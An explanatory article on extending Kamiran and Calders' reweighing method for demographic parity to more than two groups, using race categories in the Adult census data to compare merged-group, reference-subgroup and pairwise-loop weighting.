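# Reweighing for demographic parity with more than two groups: the reference-subgroup method

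## Demographic parity and reweighing with two groups

Reweighing adjusts the training data of a machine-learning classifier so that the classifier is less likely to favour one group of people over another. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a case, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse it". A learning algorithm produces the classifier by finding patterns in the training data, which consists of past cases with known labels. If loan officers used to favour men over women, a classifier that accurately reproduces their decisions will tend to do the same. Reweighing does not change the past cases or their labels. It gives some cases more weight than others, so that the favourable label is equally common among men and women in the weighted data.

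Researchers usually sort fairness methods in machine learning by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing methods, such as reweighing, alter the training data, in-processing methods alter the learning algorithm, and post-processing methods alter the outputs of a finished classifier. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) note in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* that pre-processing methods have had less attention than the others, although they are simple and work with any type of classifier.

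*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives the standard account of reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders first proposed with Mykola Pechenizkiy in 2009. The account covers one characteristic with two values, such as sex recorded as male or female. Race, religion and national origin usually have more than two values. With several groups, someone has to decide which rate of favourable labels they should all share. One option is to pick a single group as the reference and reweigh the others to match its rate. This option and the alternatives all modify the two-group method.

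### Measuring the gap between two groups

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, across which one wants to compare outcomes. People with the same value of the attribute form a subgroup. Each record in the data describes one person and has either a favourable label (+) or an unfavourable label (−). The positive rate of a subgroup is the share of its members who have the favourable label. One can compute it from the labels in the data or from the labels that a classifier predicts, and the two rates can differ a good deal.

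Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when all subgroups have the same positive rate. The label is then statistically independent of the sensitive attribute, so knowing a person's subgroup does not change the probability that they have the favourable label.

For two subgroups, Kamiran and Calders measure the departure from parity as a difference. They call one subgroup favoured (w) and the other deprived (b), and subtract:

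difference = P(+ | w) − P(+ | b)

A difference of zero means parity, and a negative difference means that the supposedly deprived subgroup does better. They chose the difference because someone testing whether an employer hires men and women at different rates would normally use a statistic with this difference in its numerator. The test shows whether a gap is likely to be real, and the difference measures its size. They grant that similar arguments would support a ratio or a measure from information theory.

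The ratio is the more common choice where the law is in view. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, use the disparate impact ratio, which divides the positive rate of the minority by that of the majority:

ratio = P(+ | minority) / P(+ | majority)

A ratio of 1 means parity, and smaller ratios mean the minority is worse off. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, flags ratios below 0.8.

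The difference and the ratio of two groups' positive rates give the same definition of parity but measure the distance from it differently. Rates of 4% and 2% differ by two percentage points and have a ratio of 0.5, while rates of 92% and 90% also differ by two points but have a ratio of 0.98. The ratio also depends on which label is counted. If 4% of one group and 2% of another get a loan, then 96% and 98% are refused, so the ratio is 0.5 for approvals and about 0.98 for refusals, while the size of the difference is two points for both.

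Kamiran and Calders thought demographic parity too strong a standard for many uses. In their car insurance example, more men than women have had two or more accidents, so an insurer who looks only at past accidents will refuse more men. They regard this as acceptable because the accidents explain the gap. Demographic parity compares only the overall rates, so it makes no allowance for such explanations, and neither does reweighing in its basic form.

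### Deriving the weights

Deleting the column for sex before training often does little to stop a classifier from favouring men, because other columns carry much of the same information. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on US census data to predict high incomes. The gap between men and women in the predictions was 16.48 percentage points with sex among the inputs and 16.65 without it. On Dutch census data, deleting the column roughly halved the gap, from 34.91 points to 17.92.

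Another remedy, called massaging, changes the labels of a few women from − to + and of the same number of men from + to −. This brings the data to parity but, unlike reweighing, records outcomes that never happened.

The idea is to compare the data with what they would look like if the label were independent of the sensitive attribute. Under independence, the share of records that are both female and positive would be the share of women multiplied by the share of positives. Kamiran and Calders call this the expected share. The weight of a record is the expected share of its combination of subgroup and label, divided by the share that the data actually contain:

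W = expected share / observed share

Reweighing gives a combination of group and label a weight above 1 if it is rarer than it would be under independence, and a weight below 1 if it is more common.

A little algebra turns this into a simpler form. Let p_a be the share of all records that belong to subgroup a, let r_a be the positive rate of that subgroup, and let r be the positive rate of the whole dataset. The expected share of positive records from subgroup a is p_a × r. The observed share is p_a × r_a. The size of the subgroup cancels, which leaves

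W(a, +) = r / r_a

The same steps for the unfavourable label, with expected share p_a × (1 − r) and observed share p_a × (1 − r_a), give

W(a, −) = (1 − r) / (1 − r_a)

The weights depend only on how each subgroup's positive rate compares with the overall rate, so subgroups with equal positive rates get the same weights regardless of their size.

The weights bring every subgroup to the positive rate of the whole dataset, r, without changing the subgroup's total weight. Suppose subgroup a has n_a members. It has n_a × r_a positive records, each with a weight of r / r_a, so their weights add up to n_a × r. In the same way, the weights of its negative records add up to n_a × (1 − r). The subgroup's total weight is therefore still n_a, and its weighted positive rate is r. Because this holds for every subgroup, the positive rate of the whole dataset also stays at r.

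These two conditions, an unchanged total weight and a positive rate of r, also determine the weights if all records with the same subgroup and label have the same weight. Parity alone would allow any positive rate that both subgroups shared. Kamiran and Calders hold the overall rate fixed because they are considering decisions that allocate something scarce, such as bank loans or university places.

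The formula fails only when all the records in a subgroup have the same label. If a subgroup has no positive records, r_a is zero and there are none to weight upwards. The same problem occurs if it has no negative records.

Kamiran and Calders illustrate the method with ten job applicants, five women and five men. The employer accepted two of the women and four of the men, so the positive rates are 40% and 80%. The difference is 40 percentage points and the ratio is 0.5. Six of the ten applicants were accepted, so r is 0.6.

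| Subgroup and label | Records | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |

The short formula gives the same weights, 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for an accepted woman and 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 for a rejected man. After weighting, women and men each have a total weight of five, of which accepted applicants make up three. Massaging would reach the same 60% acceptance rate in both groups by relabelling one rejected woman as accepted and one accepted man as rejected.

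The last row of the table shows a drawback of the method. Only one man was rejected, and his record now has as much weight as those of the three rejected women combined. He is a non-native university graduate who applied for a job in healthcare. His is the only record from which a learning algorithm can learn what distinguishes rejected men, and the weighting doubles the influence of anything unusual about him. Here the problem is an artefact of a toy example with ten applicants, but it can also occur in a large dataset wherever one combination of subgroup and label has few records.

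### How a learning algorithm uses the weights

Some algorithms learn by counting. A naive Bayes classifier estimates probabilities from how often each attribute value occurs with each label, and a decision tree algorithm compares possible splits by counting the labels on either side. In these algorithms, a record with weight 1.5 counts as one and a half records. With the weights, the success rate computed for women rises from two in five to three in five.

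Other algorithms, such as logistic regression and neural networks, learn by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the current predictions fit the labels. According to Oldfield and colleagues, the algorithm multiplies each record's contribution to the loss by its weight during training, then adds up the results. In the example of the ten applicants, an error on an accepted woman counts 1.5 times as much as it would without weights and an error on an accepted man 0.75 times as much, so the same error adds twice as much to the loss when the accepted applicant is a woman. Kamiran and Calders therefore describe reweighing as an instance of cost-sensitive learning, the branch of machine learning in which some mistakes count more than others.

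For algorithms that cannot take weights, they propose sampling. In one example, there are 40 records, 20 in each subgroup. The deprived subgroup has 8 positives and 12 negatives, and the favoured one has 12 positives and 8 negatives. If subgroup and outcome were independent, each combination of the two would have 10 records. The user draws 10 records from each combination with replacement, so some records from the small combinations are repeated and some from the large ones drop out. A variant, preferential sampling, duplicates or drops borderline records, which a preliminary model gives a middling chance of success, on the reasoning that discrimination is most likely to have decided the outcome in close cases.

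In all these versions, the sensitive attribute is needed to compute the weights, but the finished classifier can make predictions without it. Kamiran and Calders wanted this because they thought it contradictory to use a person's sex to ensure that a decision does not depend on sex, and because they saw a legal risk for anyone accountable for the decisions. They also left the test data unweighted, since the classifier has to be applied to the population as it is. The algebra above guarantees parity only in the weighted training data, so how close the predictions come to parity has to be measured.

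### The restriction to one attribute with two values

Kamiran and Calders limit themselves to a single sensitive attribute with two values and a label with two values. They describe handling several sensitive attributes at once as a harder problem and leave it for later work. In their example dataset, Black women are at a disadvantage and white women are favoured, while women as a whole still do worse than men. Comparing women with men would show the overall gap but not the difference between Black and white women.

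The derivation of the weights barely depends on there being two subgroups, because it compares each subgroup separately with the whole. The measures depend on it much more. Two subgroups have one difference and one ratio between them, but five subgroups form ten pairs, each with its own difference and ratio, and one has to decide which of these matter.

### The Adult income data

The example with several subgroups is the Adult dataset, also known as Census Income, which records race in five categories. Barry Becker extracted it from the US Census Bureau's 1994 data, and he and Ronny Kohavi released it in May 1996. Becker kept only people over 16 who worked at least some hours and had an adjusted gross income above $100. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), which documents the datasets that fairness researchers use, it has 48,842 records, about 7% of them with missing values.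 The task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year, which is the favourable label, from attributes such as age, education, occupation and weekly hours.

Sex in the Adult data provides a full-scale example of the two-group method. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) gives positive rates of 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women. The overall rate is 23.9%, so the formula gives weights of about 2.2 for high-earning women, 0.85 for other women, 0.79 for high-earning men and 1.09 for other men. When Oldfield and colleagues applied reweighing to Adult, the difference between the two groups' positive rates fell from 19.5 percentage points to zero and their ratio rose from 0.36 to 1, while the overall positive rate did not change.

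The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* page lists five categories for race: White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. The repository provides the records in a training file and a test file. The training file has 32,561 records, with the following numbers of high earners by race.

| Race category | High earners | All records | Share of file | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
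| White | 7,117 | 27,816 | 85.4% | 25.6% |
| Black | 387 | 3,124 | 9.6% | 12.4% |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 276 | 1,039 | 3.2% | 26.6% |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 36 | 311 | 1.0% | 11.6% |
| Other | 25 | 271 | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| All | 7,841 | 32,561 | 100% | 24.1% |

The race totals match a statistical profile of the file by YData, which makes software for inspecting datasets, and the total of 7,841 high earners matches Kohavi and Becker's *adult-census* (2014) on the data-sharing site OpenML. These totals are counts of records and don't use the file's survey weights, which estimate how many people in the population each record represents. The survey weights are unrelated to reweighing, and Kamiran and Calders left them out of their experiments.

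The White and Asian-Pac-Islander rates are above the overall rate, and the other three are far below it. The overall rate is close to the White rate because White records make up most of the file. The Black rate is 13.2 percentage points lower than the White rate, and the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.48.

The difference between two groups' rates and the ratio of those rates can give opposite answers about which population is closer to parity. *FairTest* (2015), which introduced a tool for finding disparities in data, examined 24,421 of the Adult records, half the total. Among these, 12.2% of Black people and 25.1% of white people had high incomes, a difference of 12.9 points and a ratio of 0.49. Among those aged 42 or under who worked no more than 55 hours a week, the rates were 6.7% and 17.2%. This subset is closer to parity by the difference, which is 10.5 points, but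 further from it by the ratio, which is 0.39.

Adult has well-known weaknesses as a benchmark. It describes the United States in 1994. Its label records whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, not a decision anyone made about that person. Besse and colleagues use the label to imitate a bank's assessment of borrowers, but concede that predicting someone's income involves no discrimination in itself. *Retiring Adult* (2021), the main critique of the dataset, also showed that moving the $50,000 threshold changes the size of the measured disparity, so findings about fairness interventions on Adult may partly depend on where the threshold is set.

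*Retiring Adult* offers a replacement, ACSIncome, which comes from a different census survey and lets the user choose the income threshold. The *acs income* page of Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, lists 1,664,500 records from 2018. ACSIncome also has finer race categories, separating Asian people from Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, whom Adult groups together. Researchers still use Adult, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* called it the standard fairness benchmark in August 2026. Adult's age doesn't matter for working through the weights, because the formulas take the rates as given, but those rates don't describe incomes today.

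The small categories are a more serious problem for a study of several subgroups. Besse and colleagues warn that estimates of the disparate impact ratio can be unstable when group sizes are very unequal, and they recommend reporting confidence intervals. In the training file, the category Other has 25 high earners among 271 people, so a standard 95% interval for its rate runs from about 6% to 13%. The rate also changes with the choice of file. *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (2022) breaks down a version of Adult that combines both files and omits incomplete rows, leaving 45,222 records. The White and Black rates barely change, at 26.2% and 12.6%, but the rate for Other rises to 12.7%, from 45 high earners among 353 people. Other is then slightly above Amer-Indian-Eskimo, at 12.2%, whereas in the training file it has the lowest rate of the five categories.

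## Merging the race categories into two groups

The quickest way to apply reweighing to five race categories is to merge them into two. Kamiran and Calders, who regard this step as easy, keep the category they consider deprived, such as Black, and replace all the other values with a single new one. Fairness software often keeps White instead and merges the other categories into "non-White". The two-group formulas then apply unchanged in either case.

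### Why researchers merge

One reason to merge the race categories is that some are small. In the Adult training file, the category Other has so few people that the 95% interval for its positive rate is about seven percentage points wide. The non-White categories together have 724 high earners among 4,745 people, which narrows the interval to between 14% and 16%. A larger group is also less likely to have no positive records, which would make the weight formula fail.

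Merging also leaves one ratio to report instead of ten, which makes it easier to rank methods on a benchmark. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, suspect that this convenience partly explains why two-group comparisons are so common. They reviewed 69 publications that use COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, that has six race categories. Of the 59 that gave enough information, 53 ended up with two groups and only one kept all six categories. More publications dropped the people in some categories (38) than merged categories (20).

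Some algorithms accept only two groups. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) found that researchers gave this as one technical reason for their choice of race categories, along with small samples and computing time. Of 60 papers from a leading fairness conference, 24 used specific race categories, in 14 different schemes, and only nine of those 24 justified their choice.

Reweighing can handle more than two groups, although some researchers believe it can't. *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) lists it among the methods that work only with binary attributes, and for that reason studies sex alone. Even research on several attributes at once tends to merge race categories. *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) extends two-group methods to combinations of race and gender, but tests the extension on Adult with race divided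 only into white and non-white, which gives four subgroups.

### Two groups in the software

The original reweighing class in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit first released by IBM, takes a list of privileged groups and a list of unprivileged groups. It computes only four weights, one for each combination of list and label, so putting Black and Asian-Pac-Islander in the unprivileged list merges them. Records that match neither list keep their old weights but still count towards the overall positive rate. If White were the only privileged group and Black the only unprivileged group, the class would bring both groups' weighted positive rates to 24.1% on the Adult training file and leave the rates of the other three categories unchanged.

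The merging often happens before reweighing, when the user loads the data. By default, the Adult dataset class in AIF360 treats White as the privileged value of race, and the toolkit's base class for datasets codes every other value as unprivileged. A separate loading function in AIF360 has a setting, on by default, that groups all non-white races together. This setting changes the sensitive attribute but normally leaves the race column in the classifier's inputs unchanged, so the classifier can be trained on five race categories while the weights are based on only two.

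Holistic AI, another open-source library, has a similar design. Its reweighing code takes two lists, group_a and group_b, that record whether each person belongs to that group. If the user selects race in the Adult data, its data-loading code makes White group_a and Black group_b. The other three categories, about 5% of the training file, belong to neither. For another census dataset, the same code compares White with Non-White, so the "race" results for the two datasets come from different comparisons. Other software accepts any number of groups.

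### White against everyone else in Adult

In the training file, 15.3% of non-White people have high incomes, compared with 25.6% of White people, a ratio of 0.60. Taken separately, the four non-White groups have ratios to the White rate of 0.36 for Other, 0.45 for Amer-Indian-Eskimo, 0.48 for Black and 1.04 for Asian-Pac-Islander, none of which is close to 0.60.

The merged rate is an average weighted by the size of each category. Asian-Pac-Islander people make up 22% of the non-White group but 38% of its high earners, and without them the ratio would be 0.47. If the file had twice as many of them and no category's positive rate changed, the ratio would rise to 0.68, and the non-White group would look closer to parity.

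Reweighing the merged data starts from the overall positive rate of 24.1%. The weights for non-White records are

W(non-White, +) = 0.241 / 0.153 ≈ 1.58

W(non-White, −) = 0.759 / 0.847 ≈ 0.90

White records get weights of 0.94 and 1.02. Both groups have a weighted positive rate of 24.1%, so the ratio of their rates is exactly 1. The rates are not equal across the five original categories.

| Race category | Original positive rate | Rate after reweighing | Ratio to White after reweighing |
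|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25.6% | 24.1% | 1 |
| Black | 12.4% | 19.9% | 0.83 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 26.6% | 38.9% | 1.62 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 11.6% | 18.7% | 0.78 |
| Other | 9.2% | 15.2% | 0.63 |

The method helps the three categories with low rates. The gap between Black and White people falls from 13.2 percentage points to 4.1. But Asian-Pac-Islander people, who were one point above White people, are now almost 15 points above them. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five rates grows from 17.3 to 23.7 points.

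The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds, the number of positive records divided by the number of negative ones. All four non-White categories get the same two weights, so reweighing multiplies the odds in each of them by the same number, 1.58 / 0.90, or about 1.76. In general, if r is the overall positive rate and r_m is the rate of the merged group, then

new odds = old odds × [r / (1 − r)] / [r_m / (1 − r_m)]

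This multiplier brings the merged group exactly to the overall rate of 24.1%. A category inside the group reaches that rate only if it started at the group's average of 15.3%. Black, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other started below that average and remain below 24.1%. Asian-Pac-Islander started well above it and ends at the 38.9% shown in the table, because its 276 high earners and 763 other members count as about 436 and 684 after weighting.

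An audit that kept the categories separate would show the new gap. The four-fifths rule compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate and flags any group below 80% of it. Before reweighing, the White rate was 96% of the Asian-Pac-Islander rate. In the reweighed data it is 62%, so the rule would flag the White category as well as the three it already flagged.

The weights also change the relative sizes of the categories. The non-White group keeps its total weight of 4,745, but within it the total for Asian-Pac-Islander rises from 1,039 to about 1,119 and the total for Black falls from 3,124 to about 3,063. Computing separate weights for each category with the same formula would have left these totals unchanged.

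### Drawing the line elsewhere

The result depends heavily on which categories are merged. Kamiran and Calders' rule, with Black as the deprived value, puts the other four categories in the favoured group. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) instead groups White with Asian-Pac-Islander in Adult and merges the remaining three categories. Applying the reweighing formula to the training file under each scheme gives the following positive rates.

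| Race category | White against the rest | Black against the rest | White and Asian-Pac-Islander against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.1% | 24.3% | 24.0% |
| Black | 19.9% | 24.1% | 24.6% |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 38.9% | 25.3% | 25.0% |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 18.7% | 10.9% | 23.2% |
| Other | 15.2% | 8.7% | 19.0% |

Reweighing with Black people as one group and everyone else as the other brings the two groups to parity, and White and Asian-Pac-Islander people end up close to the same rate. But it leaves the two smallest categories slightly worse off. Amer-Indian-Eskimo falls from 11.6% to 10.9% and Other from 9.2% to 8.7%, because high earners in these categories now belong to the favoured group and lose weight.

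The division in the last column does much better because it groups categories with similar positive rates. Four of the five categories end up within about one percentage point of 24.1%, and only Other is clearly below. But finding such a division requires knowing the five rates, and anyone who knows them can compute separate weights for all five categories. A division that works for this label also might not work for another income threshold or a label such as loan approval.

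### Treating groups as substitutes

The merged calculation counts a high-earning Asian-Pac-Islander person and a high-earning Black person both as non-White positives. Parity between the merged groups requires a certain number of these positives, but they can come from any of the non-White categories. On the training file, a classifier would need to give the favourable label to about 1,143 non-White people to match the overall rate. In an extreme and unrealistic case, it could pick all 1,039 Asian-Pac-Islander people and only 104 of the other 3,706, which is under 3%. The ratio would still be 1, the same as if the labels were distributed evenly.

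Critics of fairness research have objected to this kind of substitution for some time. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) argued that methods which reduce race to a handful of values tend to treat racial groups as interchangeable, and so hide what is particular to the oppression of each. Wang (2025) extends the objection in *Identities are not Interchangeable*. Wang mainly criticizes the habit of applying a method designed for one sensitive attribute, such as sex, to another, such as race, without asking whether it fits. Wang also discusses the groups within one attribute, and several of those points apply directly to a merged category.

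People fall outside the main categories for different reasons. Multiracial people share characteristics with several groups, while non-binary people are by definition distinct from both men and women. Counting a person in two groups may therefore be informative for race but harmful for gender. A leftover category can also consist mostly of one group that its name doesn't mention. Wang cites research showing that 97% of those in the US census category "Some other race" in 2000 were Hispanic. That figure doesn't apply to the Other category in the Adult data, but it is a reason to find out who is in such a category before merging it with another.

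A group's share of the population also varies by place. American Indian and Alaska Native people are about 3% of the US population but about 22% of Alaska's, so a merge that makes little difference in a national dataset could hide a large part of the population in a local one. Measuring harm to a broad group can also miss harm to a smaller group inside it. In the Adult calculation, for example, Other is at 15.2%, while the larger group that contains it is at 24.1%.

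Wang says that many measures, such as wage gaps, may work well for any group, but asks for an explicit justification each time. This seems a modest request for reweighing, because the odds formula already gives the condition under which merging does not harm parity. The merged categories must have the same positive rate, which one can check before computing any weights. This check does not show whether the categories belong together for other reasons, since two groups may have equal rates of high income but face different obstacles to earning one.

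### When merging is defensible

Merging is easiest to justify when a category has almost no members. Even if it has two or three positive records, their weights will depend mostly on chance. Simson and colleagues oppose routinely merging or dropping small groups, because this excludes vulnerable people from the analysis and makes their exclusion look normal. They concede that separate results for small groups can be unstable and that this problem has no easy solution. They prefer measures that report the uncertainty.

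A limited merge does less harm than reducing the categories to two groups. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) combines Amer-Indian-Eskimo with Other in the Adult data because the former has very few entries, and keeps the remaining three categories separate. In the training file, the combined category has 61 high earners among 582 people, a rate of 10.5% with an interval from about 8% to 13%. The two original rates are too close to distinguish with so few people. Reweighing the combined category to 24.1% puts Amer-Indian-Eskimo at 26.2% and Other at 21.6%, a much smaller error than the one for Asian-Pac-Islander people above. The merge is still done for statistical convenience, and it supports no conclusion about either group separately.

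Merging can also be right when the question is about the merged group. Someone might want to know whether White applicants have an advantage over all others taken together, and the ratio of 0.60 measures this for incomes in Adult. Wang notes that a label such as "gender minority" may be a deliberate grouping, meant to build alliances. In such cases the merged ratio is a legitimate result, as long as nobody reads it as the ratio for each of the groups that were merged.

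Whatever the reason for merging, keeping the original race column and computing each category's weighted positive rate before training takes little work. When the two groups were White and everyone else, this check would have shown the 38.9% rate for Asian-Pac-Islander people.

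## Reweighing each subgroup against a reference subgroup

Computing separate weights for each category avoids the errors that merging categories causes. The reference-subgroup method leaves one subgroup's records unweighted and reweighs every other subgroup to match its positive rate. If White is the reference in the Adult training file, all five race categories have a positive rate of 25.6% after reweighing.

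### The algorithm

As before, r_a is the positive rate of subgroup a. Let R be the reference subgroup and r_R its positive rate. The method has five steps.

1. Count the members and the positive records in each subgroup, and compute each r_a.
2. Choose R. It must contain both positive and negative records.
3. Give every record in R a weight of 1.
4. In every other subgroup a, give positive records the weight W(a, +) = r_R / r_a and negative records the weight W(a, −) = (1 − r_R) / (1 − r_a).
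5. Compute the weighted positive rate of each subgroup and check that it equals r_R.

The formulas in step 4 are the two-group formulas with r, the positive rate of the whole dataset, replaced by r_R. No published paper seems to define reweighing this way, so the method is best read as a small derivation from Kamiran and Calders, without the experimental record of their version.

Replacing r with r_R changes every group except the reference and lets the overall positive rate change, whereas the original weights change both groups and keep the overall rate fixed. In the two-group example of ten job applicants, two of the five women and four of the five men were accepted, and the original weights bring both groups to 60%. With men as the reference, the men keep a weight of 1, each accepted woman gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, and each rejected woman gets 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33. Both groups and the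 dataset as a whole then have a positive rate of 80%. With women as the reference, both groups are at 40%, and the one rejected man has a weight of 3.

### Why every pair reaches parity

The calculation that showed parity for the two-group weights also works with r_R in place of r. In a subgroup a with n_a members, including at least one with each label, the positive records have a total weight of n_a × r_R and the negative ones n_a × (1 − r_R). These add up to n_a, so the subgroup keeps its original total weight, and its weighted positive rate is r_R. The reference subgroup has the same rate because its weights are all 1. The ratio of weighted positive rates for any two subgroups a and b is therefore r_R / r_R = 1.

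The proof holds for any number of subgroups. With five subgroups, the method compares four of them with the reference, yet all ten pairs reach a ratio of 1, including pairs such as Black and Other that don't involve the reference.

More than one set of weights can match each subgroup's favourable rate to that of an unchanged reference. One option is to leave the negative records in subgroup a at weight 1 and weight the positive ones by the odds of a favourable label in R divided by the odds in a. For Black people in Adult, with White as the reference, this gives high earners a weight of 2.43 and also brings the rate to 25.6%. But it raises the total weight of Black records from 3,124 to about 3,678, so the reweighing changes how much the subgroup counts as well as how common the favourable label is within it. If records with the same subgroup and label must get the same weight, only the formulas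 in step 4 bring each subgroup to r_R and preserve its total weight.

### White as the reference in Adult

In the training file, the White rate is 25.59% and the Black rate is 12.39%. The weights for Black records are

W(Black, +) = 0.2559 / 0.1239 ≈ 2.07

W(Black, −) = 0.7441 / 0.8761 ≈ 0.85

The same calculation for the other categories gives the following results.

| Race category | Weight of high earners | Weight of others | Weighted high earners | Total weight |
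|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 1 | 7,117 | 27,816 |
| Black | 2.07 | 0.85 | 799 | 3,124 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 0.96 | 1.01 | 266 | 1,039 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 2.21 | 0.84 | 80 | 311 |
| Other | 2.77 | 0.82 | 69 | 271 |
| All | | | 8,331 | 32,561 |

Each category now has a weighted positive rate of 25.6%. The rate for Asian-Pac-Islander people falls by about one percentage point, whereas merging the categories into White and non-White raised it to 38.9%. The weighted number of high earners in the whole file rises 6%, from 7,841 to 8,331.

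Other, the category with the least data, gets the largest weight. Each of its 25 high earners counts as almost three people, so whatever those 25 happen to have in common will strongly influence a model trained on the weighted data. Parity in the weighted data is exact, but the original rate of high earners in Other is so uncertain that a new sample could easily produce a weight of 2 or 4 instead of 2.77.

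### Related methods

*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) illustrates demographic parity by holding one group's results fixed. In its insurance example, a model classified 42% of men's claims and 67% of women's as legitimate, the favourable outcome. The corrected version leaves women's results unchanged and raises men's rate to 67%. Only the men's results get worse, as the new model detects just 3 of 12 illegitimate claims by men, compared with 6 of 9 by women. The example adjusts predictions for two groups, whereas the reference-subgroup method adjusts training weights for any number of groups.

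Fairness measures also often use a reference group. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, assign one value of a sensitive attribute to the privileged group and treat all other values as marginalised groups. This notation works for two or more values and shows which comparisons to make, but it does not provide weights.

Methods that change how a classifier is trained for many groups tend to avoid a reference subgroup. *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* deliberately has no privileged group, and defines parity as every subgroup having the same rate as the whole dataset. It applies a two-group method to each pair of subgroups, then combines each person's results by a vote. Five race categories would give ten pairs, and each person would be in four of them. *FairReweighing* (2025) extends reweighing itself, but to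 predicting numbers, and it aims at a fairness criterion called separation, which compares predictions among cases with the same true outcome. Its test with several attributes used the percentages of Black, White and Asian residents in US communities. Depending on the version, measured unfairness fell from 0.201 to 0.051 or 0.022 for the Black percentage and from 0.274 to 0.048 or 0.022 for the White percentage. It stayed at 0.002 for the Asian percentage.

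### Running the two-group method on one pair after another

Someone who has two-group software might try to get the same result with a loop. The loop reweighs the reference and the first subgroup, then the reference and the second, and so on, each time using only the records of that pair and the weights from the previous step. This fails because the two-group method changes both members of a pair. It brings them to the average of their current rates, weighted by size:

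shared rate = (n_R × rate of R + n_a × rate of a) / (n_R + n_a)

The next step then changes the reference again, and the subgroup from the previous step no longer matches it.

The error is largest when the intended reference is small. For example, the reference could be Other, with 271 people and a rate of 9.2%, paired with White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander and Amer-Indian-Eskimo in that order.

| Step | Paired with Other | Rate of Other before | Shared rate after |
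|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 9.2% | 25.4% |
| 2 | Black | 25.4% | 13.4% |
| 3 | Asian-Pac-Islander | 13.4% | 23.8% |
| 4 | Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 23.8% | 17.3% |

White records outnumber those in Other by about a hundred to one, so the first step raises the rate for Other almost to the White rate and hardly changes the White rate. At the end, the White rate is 25.4% and the Black rate is 13.4%, so the ratio between them has improved only from 0.48 to 0.53. The rate for Other, the intended reference, has gone from 9.2% to 17.3%, and only Amer-Indian-Eskimo, the last category in the loop, matches it.

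A different order gives different weights. The table below compares a fixed reference with two orders of the loop, and with ten passes in the first order.

| Race category | Original rate | Other as fixed reference | One pass, White first | One pass in reverse | Ten passes, White first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25.6% | 9.2% | 25.4% | 25.5% | 24.9% |
| Black | 12.4% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
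| Asian-Pac-Islander | 26.6% | 9.2% | 23.8% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 11.6% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.5% | 18.8% |
| Other | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 25.5% | 18.8% |

Amer-Indian-Eskimo ends at 17.3% if it comes last and at 10.5%, below its starting rate, if it comes first. Nothing about the people in this category justifies the difference. The fixed-reference method avoids this problem because each subgroup's weights depend only on its own rate and r_R.

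### What happens if the loop keeps running

Repeating the loop eventually brings all subgroups to the overall rate of 24.1%, not to the reference's original rate. Each step replaces two rates with their weighted average and leaves the total weight of both subgroups unchanged. The weighted number of positives in the whole file therefore stays at 7,841. If the rates converge to a common value, that value must be 7,841 / 32,561.

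To see that they do converge, measure how far the rates are from the overall rate r with

V = sum over all subgroups of n_a × (current rate of a − r)²

Averaging the rates of R and a lowers V by

[n_R × n_a / (n_R + n_a)] × (rate of R − rate of a)²

V can't be negative, so these reductions can't add up to more than its starting value. The gap between R and the subgroup reweighed against it at each step must therefore shrink towards zero. No step changes a rate by more than the gap at that step, so the changes also shrink towards zero, and all the rates converge.

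This takes a long time with Other as the intended reference, because a small subgroup can carry only a little weight between the large ones. After ten passes, the White rate is still more than five percentage points above the rest. In the long run, the remaining gaps shrink by a little under 10% per pass. The Asian-Pac-Islander rate also overshoots, falling from 26.6% to below 19% before it starts to rise towards 24.1%.

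With White as the intended reference, the same faulty loop makes the rates nearly equal. One pass through the other categories, from Black to Other in the order of the table, leaves all five rates between 24.0% and 24.4%, and a second pass brings them within about a hundredth of a percentage point of each other. White is so large that its rate barely changes after the first pairing. A programmer who tested the loop only with White as the reference could easily miss the mistake, because the ratios would all be close to 1. The mistake would show in the White rate, which would be 24.1% instead of 25.6%.

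Some versions of the loop don't converge. If the code computes each pair's weights from the original counts and overwrites the reference's weights each time, later passes repeat the first. With Other as the reference, the Black rate would stay at 12.1%, slightly below where it began. The remedy in either case is to compute r_R once, from the unweighted data, and never change the weights in R. If the aim is to give every subgroup the overall rate, common-rate weights do so in one step.

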